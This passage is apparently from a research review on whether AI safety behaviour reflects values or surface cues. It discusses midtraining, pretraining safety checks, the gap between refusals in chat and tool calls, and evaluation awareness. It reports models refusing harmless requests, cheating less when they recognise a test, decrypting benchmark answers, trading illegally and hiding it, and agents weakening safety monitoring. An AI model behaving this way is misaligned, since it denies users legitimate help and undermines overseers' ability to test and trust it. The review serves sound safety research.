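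If the preference is merely inactive, a reminder should help. Baines and colleagues tested this with versions of Gemma 3 27B. Telling the models to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, made no significant difference. Only giving them the full rules had an effect, and that would probably work on any model that follows instructions. The failed reminders are evidence against an untriggered value, though another cue might have worked.

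Profit may instead have outweighed the charter. After the conflicting examples, models followed the charter less as doing so became more expensive, as we would expect if they were weighing it against profit. But a model that chose only by profit could show a similar pattern if it sometimes misjudged small price differences. A better test would give the crew favoured by the charter the same price as the best alternative. If the charter still influenced the midtrained model's choices, that model should choose the favoured crew more often than a model that had not been trained on text about the charter.

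When the reasoning models quoted the charter and then chose profit, it looks more like profit outweighed the charter. But Baines and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. If the models had forgotten some, the rules they remembered might not have forbidden choosing the cheapest crew.

A simpler explanation for most of these results is that the models knew about the charter but did not value it. The documents taught them what dispatchers in this world do and why. When the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the models used that knowledge to work out what was wanted. When a few examples pointed to profit, they learned to seek profit but could still describe the charter. Fukui describes a similar gap in patients who mastered the vocabulary of their treatment but did not change their behaviour. On this account, even the model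 that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time may have done so without valuing it, only because nothing in its training had suggested otherwise.

### Midtraining without safety training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose well in situations that tempted them to misbehave, and another on the same number in which AIs chose badly. They skipped this stage for a third version. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and question answering.

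The effects of the documents shrank as the tests became less like them:

- On multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do, the version trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller on questions taken from a textbook, which were less similar to the documents.
- In chat, the good and bad examples led to similar scores on five of seven tests. On one of the other two, which concerned human well-being, the version that had read about badly behaved AIs did better.
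- On tasks that the model carried out as an agent, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

Some of the multiple-choice questions were used to write the documents, so the largest effect appeared where the test repeated situations from training, as encoding specificity would predict. Something else may also have influenced the chat results, because both sets of documents tended to improve scores compared with no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more salient to the model.

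None of these models had any safety training. This makes the effect of the documents easier to measure, but it meant the experiment could not test the main hope for midtraining, that it helps a model learn more from later safety examples. The models in *Teaching Claude Why* did receive such examples, and their documents discussed general principles as well as particular choices. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results seem to. Together with the stress test, they suggest that midtraining is more likely to strengthen later safety training than to replace it.

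### Safety checks during pretraining

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, during pretraining. They divided the pretraining text into short passages and used a small classifier to label each one as safe or unsafe. They inserted these labels into the text and added an end-of-text marker after every "unsafe" label. The trained model learned to judge each passage it had just written and to stop if it judged the passage unsafe. Later assistant training used the same format.

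The researchers argue that removing dangerous text isn't enough, because a model can put dangerous answers together from harmless facts. They tested this in an invented medical world with a model of 135 million weights. Knowing that a drug can cause heart failure is useful, but the same fact answers someone who asks how to cause heart failure. After the researchers removed all text explaining how to cause such harm, an attack that forced the first words of the answer still succeeded 30.6 per cent of the time. Adding safety checks cut this to 7.6 per cent without reducing accuracy on harmless questions.

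Checks learned in pretraining also worked better than checks learned only afterwards. In the main experiment, which used models with 1.7 billion weights, a model that had practised the checks throughout recognised 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 per cent for a model that learned them only in assistant training. The first model was also less likely to stop checking when attacked.

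However, false alarms also increased. The share of "unsafe" judgements that were correct fell from 97.8 to 94.9 per cent. For every 100 unsafe responses in the test, about five safe responses were wrongly flagged, up from about two. An "unsafe" judgement ends the answer, so each false alarm in use would be a case of over-refusal.

Fine-tuning could also weaken the model's habit of checking its answers. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 7 per cent of requests when the researchers mixed a few of its original safety examples into the data and added a marker at the start of each answer to prompt a check. Without these two measures, the figure was 79.5 per cent. After harmless fine-tuning, it rose from zero to 20.75 per cent. The researchers removed both measures together, so their results do not show how much the marker contributed. If it accounted for most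 of the difference, the fine-tuned model could still check its answers but no longer did so without a cue.

### Reasoning about harm before answering

Models that reason before they answer can make a similar judgement in ordinary sentences. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, most of them versions of DeepSeek's R1. When asked to classify requests as benign or harmful, these models were almost perfect, yet they answered most of the harmful requests they were given. The researchers attribute this to training on mathematics and coding, which taught the models to restate a problem and then solve it.

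Telling the models to consider harm first was not enough. One model's reasoning described a sexist email as something that would be unethical and illegal, but the model continued with it because the user had asked for it. So In and colleagues trained models to follow three steps: restate the request, explain whether and why it is harmful, then refuse or solve the problem. They used 1,000 examples, about 900 of them harmful.

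The table shows results for two of the models. "Harmful" is the average percentage of harmful requests answered across six tests, and "over-refusal" is the percentage of harmless requests refused in a test full of alarming words.

| Training | R1 7B: harmful | R1 7B: over-refusal | R1 8B: harmful | R1 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 0.4 |
| Three steps, 1,000 examples | 14.3 | 31.6 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
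| Same, without the harm assessment | 31.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| Direct refusals, no reasoning | 6.8 | 29.2 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| Three steps, 3,000 examples | 10.4 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

With 1,000 examples, the 7B model refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Tripling the number of examples almost eliminated these refusals and did not make either model answer harmful requests more often. The researchers suggest that training on a wider range of requests helped the models identify harm more accurately.

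Writing down an assessment of harm helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. The 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell by 68 percentage points with this step and by 51 without it. The 8B model's rate fell by 79 points with it and by 68 without it. Training on direct refusals also made both models much safer, but it did more damage to their performance in mathematics and coding.

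The mix of examples mattered even more. When half of the 1,000 examples were harmless, both models answered over 73 per cent of harmful requests, although every example included an assessment. The assessment format alone was not enough to make the models refuse requests they could identify as harmful.

### Does reasoning supply its own cue?

One explanation for why reasoning helps is that it lets a model supply a cue missing from the request. When a harmful request comes in an unfamiliar form, the model can restate it plainly and write that it is harmful. If refusals in training followed sentences like that, writing one can trigger a refusal however the request was worded.

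In the earlier formula, adding a training cue restores the refusal whether the value is untriggered or missing. Harmless controls distinguished the two cases there, but they can't here, because a model that judges a harmless request correctly never writes the cue. Better behaviour with reasoning therefore does not show that the model already had the value.

Training a model to write an assessment before it answers may create a value, in the limited sense used here of a state that produces the safe response because of the harm. A model has such a state if it reliably writes a correct assessment and refuses because of it. That state is partly in the text the model has just written, so the same model might lack it when it has to answer at once.

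The evidence is mixed. In the experiment with scattered fragments, GPT-oss-20b gave far more safe answers when it reasoned longer, as the explanation predicts. But the model that called the sexist email unethical still complied, and the dispatchers who quoted the charter still chose profit. Apparently, a written judgement prompts the right action only if training has connected the two. Longer reasoning may also help simply by giving the model more computation to understand a difficult request.

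Several experiments could separate these possibilities:

1. Replace the assessment with unrelated text of the same length. If the model still refuses as often, it needed the extra computation and not the judgement.
2. Exchange the assessments of a harmful and a harmless request. If the answers change to match, the written judgement has a causal effect. If the model still refuses the harmful request, something besides the sentence must be responding to the harm.
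3. Express the same judgement in words, grammar or a language that the safety examples never used. A model that refuses only after familiar phrases has learned one more surface cue.
4. Compare commands and conditionals with the assessment and without it. A self-supplied cue should help most with conditionals, where the request itself lacks the usual cue.

A related test could use the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on ethical advice. In one example, a model trained this way lists blackmail among its options in its reasoning, then rejects it as a violation of its values. The researchers could require such a model to act without writing anything first. If it behaved much worse, the training probably taught it to reason its way to the right action. If not, the change in its behaviour must come from something other than the written reasoning.

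## Evidence from publicly deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models or models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Publicly deployed models are harder to study because outsiders can rarely see their weights or training data. Outsiders usually have to vary the input and compare the responses, which is still enough to find out whether a model reacts to features unrelated to what its developer meant to teach.

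### Searching for responses to the wrong cue

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such reactions in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a chunk can contain accidental patterns. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, for example, the model may learn to answer formal prompts with code.

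The researchers' search tool, SURF, needs a written description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a large set of attributes that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and have a language model write prompts that fit them.
2. Give the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
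4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far, and make their attributes more likely to come up in the next round.

An attribute's weight in the next round is

w(a) = sum of the scores of all saved prompts that have attribute a

Suppose the saved prompts score 90, 80 and 70, the first two mention money, and only the third is in Russian. Mentioning money then has a weight of 170 (90 + 80) and Russian a weight of 70, so the next round draws money about 2.4 times as often as Russian. Each search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, so the researchers usually ran 15 in parallel and pooled the best results.

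The table shows the percentage of the 75 final outputs for each model that were real failures.

| Model | Refused a harmless request | Contradicted a correct user | Ignored the user's distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
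| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tulu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These percentages come from a search for failures, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. A score of 100 means the search's final list contained only unwarranted refusals, which a typical user might hardly ever see. Low scores are also hard to interpret. The same search easily found unwarranted refusals in the two smaller Claude models, so Opus 4.5 was probably less prone to them. But the attributes came from Tulu 3's training prompts, and the search could have missed cues specific to other developers' data.

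The refusals often seem to depend on surface features of the prompt. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help with an ordinary web programming task and warned that it was probably illegal, apparently because the function names contained "voucher" and "invoice". GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust. For these commercial models, the researchers had to infer what triggered each refusal from the prompt and the answer.

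The failures also occurred with other wordings of the same prompts. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original prompts.

A few failures depended on tiny differences in wording. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13, so it plainly knew the sum. It answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but in none of the 20 trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear pattern in which phrasings failed.

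This search counted only refusals of harmless requests. As with other cases of over-refusal, these do not show that harm has little influence on the models. To test that, researchers would need to remove the same cues from harmful requests and see whether the models still refused.

The results also apply to the models as accessed through the API without a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models. Developers have since replaced the models in the table. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Those improvements could come from either better judgement about harm or training data with fewer accidental patterns.

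### Tracing failures to training data

Tulu 3's developers published all of its training data, so Murray and colleagues could look for the source of its failures. Their second tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training answer, then sorts the prompt features into 25,000 groups. Given a failure, TURF identifies what was wrong with the answer, finds the 1,000 training-answer features most similar to that flaw, and counts which groups of prompt features appeared in the corresponding prompts. The suspected cue is the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

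Tulu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user merely asked a question in elaborate language. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 followed prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset.

Tulu 3 refused to answer a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search of its training data turned up several examples of refusals to give technical details of that phone. These examples were presumably meant to teach the model not to reveal confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13.

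TURF's counts alone are fairly weak evidence, because a feature that is common throughout the data scores highly for many behaviours. The researchers therefore changed the data and trained new models. About 250 of Tulu 3's examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the one implied by asking when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

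Models retrained without the corrections denied fewer true claims, as did models retrained with added examples of accepting true claims. All of the retrained models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims, so they had not simply become more agreeable. The corrections came from a larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, and removing that whole dataset reduced unwarranted denials further. Behaviour in one format can therefore depend on data collected for a broader purpose.

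A second test looked at a phrase that serves no function. Tulu 3 tended to end its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", and over 100,000 training examples end the same way. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it. Together, these tests show that accidental patterns in the data can cause a response, which the search on commercial models could only suggest.

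The absence of earlier text can also be part of the cue. Tulu 3 denied true inventions less often when any exchange came before the question, even if that exchange was an example of the denial. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the format only as the opening of a conversation, so extra text made the situation less like training. This resembles encoding specificity, where the empty context is part of what the model encoded.

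The versions of Tulu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters shared the same fine-tuning data, and all three learned the accidental patterns the researchers checked, though the smallest did so most consistently. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some patterns and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them.

### From chat to action

Many deployed models now act as agents that call tools to send messages, move money or change files. A model trained mostly on conversations may have learned to refuse in words without learning to avoid harmful actions. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported a failure of this kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model had learned to cheat at its training tasks, and after safety training on chat-style prompts it behaved well in chat but badly on agent tasks. This closely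 resembles conditional misalignment after fine-tuning on bad data, except that the training was closer to what developers use.

The gap also appears in models that were not trained to misbehave. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared written refusals with tool calls on 2,304 prompts. Models refused unsafe requests in text but carried them out when they could call a tool. In the worst cases, a model carried out up to 66 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its safety with tools.

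The study also examined the internal workings of five models. In four of them, the signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. We would expect this if the tool setting failed to trigger the trained safety disposition. However, restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly because the model dropped the call instead of making a safe one. Something else about having tools must have contributed, perhaps a stronger pull towards finishing the task. Because the restored signal was for refusal, the result cannot show whether these models had a disposition to avoid harm.

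Training on written refusals does carry over to actions in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, and tested them on 296 different harmful requests. Three models became less likely to call a tool for harmful requests and still called it for 94.9 to 99.0 per cent of harmless ones. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but it called the tool for only 80.7 per cent of harmless requests, so part of its improvement may have come from using the tool less in general. With one training run per model, this is pilot evidence that refusing in words and refraining from an action are not always separate habits.

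Developers report results for chat and agentic use separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often of the models compared, and refused malicious requests least often. The simplest explanation is that Opus 5.5 is more willing to help with security work in general, but a model that no longer distinguished chat from action could produce the same scores.

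Separate tests cannot distinguish these explanations, because they use different requests as well as different settings. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner comparison using fund transfers. The prompts, policies and instructions stay the same, and only the model's ability to carry out the transfer changes. If a model refuses when it cannot transfer the money but transfers it when it can, it is unlikely to have misunderstood the rule. Such a comparison would also help explain OpenAI's midtraining result, in which documents about good conduct affected answers to questions but made no significant difference on agent tasks.

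### One scenario in 200 wordings

If newer models learn rules, while older models learned particular wordings, rewording a scenario should affect the newer models less. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* tests this with a well-known scenario from November 2023, in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-4 the chance to trade illegally on inside information. GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid its reason.

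Aithos, a research foundation, wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. A quarter were much shorter than the original, a quarter slightly shorter, a quarter slightly longer and a quarter much longer. Each model received every version 100 times. The models fell into four groups:

- Llama 2 made more illegal trades as the prompt got longer, and the published wording had no special effect.
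- Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 did worst on the published prompt and versions of similar length.
- Qwen 3 almost never traded illegally on much shorter or much longer versions, but did so in about 31 per cent of trials with the published prompt. Llama 3.3 was reliable only on much shorter versions, and traded illegally in over 85 per cent of trials with the published prompt.
- Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, whatever the wording.

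Aithos concludes that older models respond to wording and length, while newer ones have learned the rule but can still have narrow blind spots. Only Sonnet 4 clearly supports the claim that newer models have learned the rule. Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 are also newer, but they show some of the largest differences between wordings in the study. The description of Llama 3.3's blind spot is also inconsistent, since one passage reports near-perfect refusal on much longer prompts, while the detailed results show frequent failures on them.

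Aithos suggests that the two newer models do worse on the published prompt because it was in their training data. This is possible, because published accounts of the scenario describe a model that makes the trade. But Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published prompt, and Aithos believes that this model was trained too early to have seen it. The original wording may be especially likely to produce the failure, which would be unsurprising, since the prompt became famous for producing it.

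The comparison also covers only one scenario and one kind of wrongdoing. The models come from different companies, so differences between generations are mixed up with differences between developers. Longer versions of the scenario may also put more pressure on the model. The most important weakness is that there was no matched scenario with a legal trade, so Sonnet 4's perfect record could reflect a grasp of the rule, a reluctance to trade at all, or recognition of a famous test.

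The Qwen 3 results suggest that the disposition was untriggered rather than completely missing, because the model refused nearly all of the much shorter and much longer versions. But they do not show that the model was responding to the illegality, because there was no legal trade for comparison.

### Signs of a test as a cue

Developers train models in artificial situations where a program or another model scores their behaviour. These situations may share features, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. If models were rewarded for restraint whenever those features were present, the features are training cues, as command form may be. A model could then behave well when it recognises a test but badly in a real situation with the same stakes, and safety tests would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

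In 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quoted Anthropic's finding that the model could recognise many alignment tests and would "generally behave unusually well" once it had. That is only a correlation, but *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on the cause. Covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed passages about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. The effect was incomplete, possibly because the model still recognised the test internally after the visible passages were removed.

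Recognition of tests has become more common since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's recognition of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

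These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. cheema argues that Anthropic should report this. That seems right, because a model that notices every test and acts no differently would be much less worrying than one that notices a few and changes its behaviour completely. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

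An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The task contained a planted opportunity to cheat. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

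| Model | Cheated without the sentence (%) | Cheated with the sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 |

The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence was chosen because a similar change had looked most informative in earlier tests, so its effect may not be typical. Another observation supports the result, however. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across a benchmark of planted opportunities, roughly a third of Opus 5.5's rate, yet it did cheat on an ordinary coding task whose flaws nobody had planted as a trap.

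If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 has some state that can produce honest work and that the sentence helps to activate. Whether that state is a value depends on why the sentence works. It may lead the model to consider whether the shortcut is wrong, in which case it triggers a value much as a category name triggers a memory. Or the model may infer that somebody is checking, and avoid cheating only to pass the inspection, not because of the harm. Researchers could compare the sentence with one that says the benchmark measures speed, and with one that calls the shortcut dishonest but doesn't mention a test. A model that responds to the wrong itself should cheat less after the sentence about dishonesty, and has no particular reason to change after the one about speed.

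Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on test awareness, quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that the effect on Gemini depends on what the model thinks the environment is for. Gemini acted unethically more often when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a test of ability, and in one case it described blackmail as the solution in its reasoning. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised a web-research benchmark and then decrypted the answers.

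These cases fit the idea of a training cue, though not obviously at first. Training usually rewards a model for solving a puzzle by any means, but rewards restraint in an alignment test. A model that has learned both should behave differently depending on whether it classifies a task as a puzzle or an alignment test. This would also explain why OpenAI treats recognition of alignment tests as a form of *metagaming*, its term for any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario.

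When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good results in particular become weaker evidence. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found higher rates of test recognition and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI changed it to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Testers also cannot rely on a model to say that it suspects a test, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put such suspicions into words.

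Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers make tests harder to recognise by removing descriptions of particular tests, training environments and monitoring methods from pretraining data. The arguments for this are mostly conceptual so far. Removing them would help with published scenarios like the insider-trading one, but a model could still learn during reinforcement learning what an artificial situation tends to look like.

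Incidents in real use avoid the problem of staged tests, but each is a single trial with no matched control. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An incident alone is not enough to show whether such an agent lacked a value against doing this or had one that the instructions failed to trigger. Evidence from inside the model can narrow the possibilities. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for a user in testing, Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive, which suggests that a value against them was outweighed or missing rather than untriggered.
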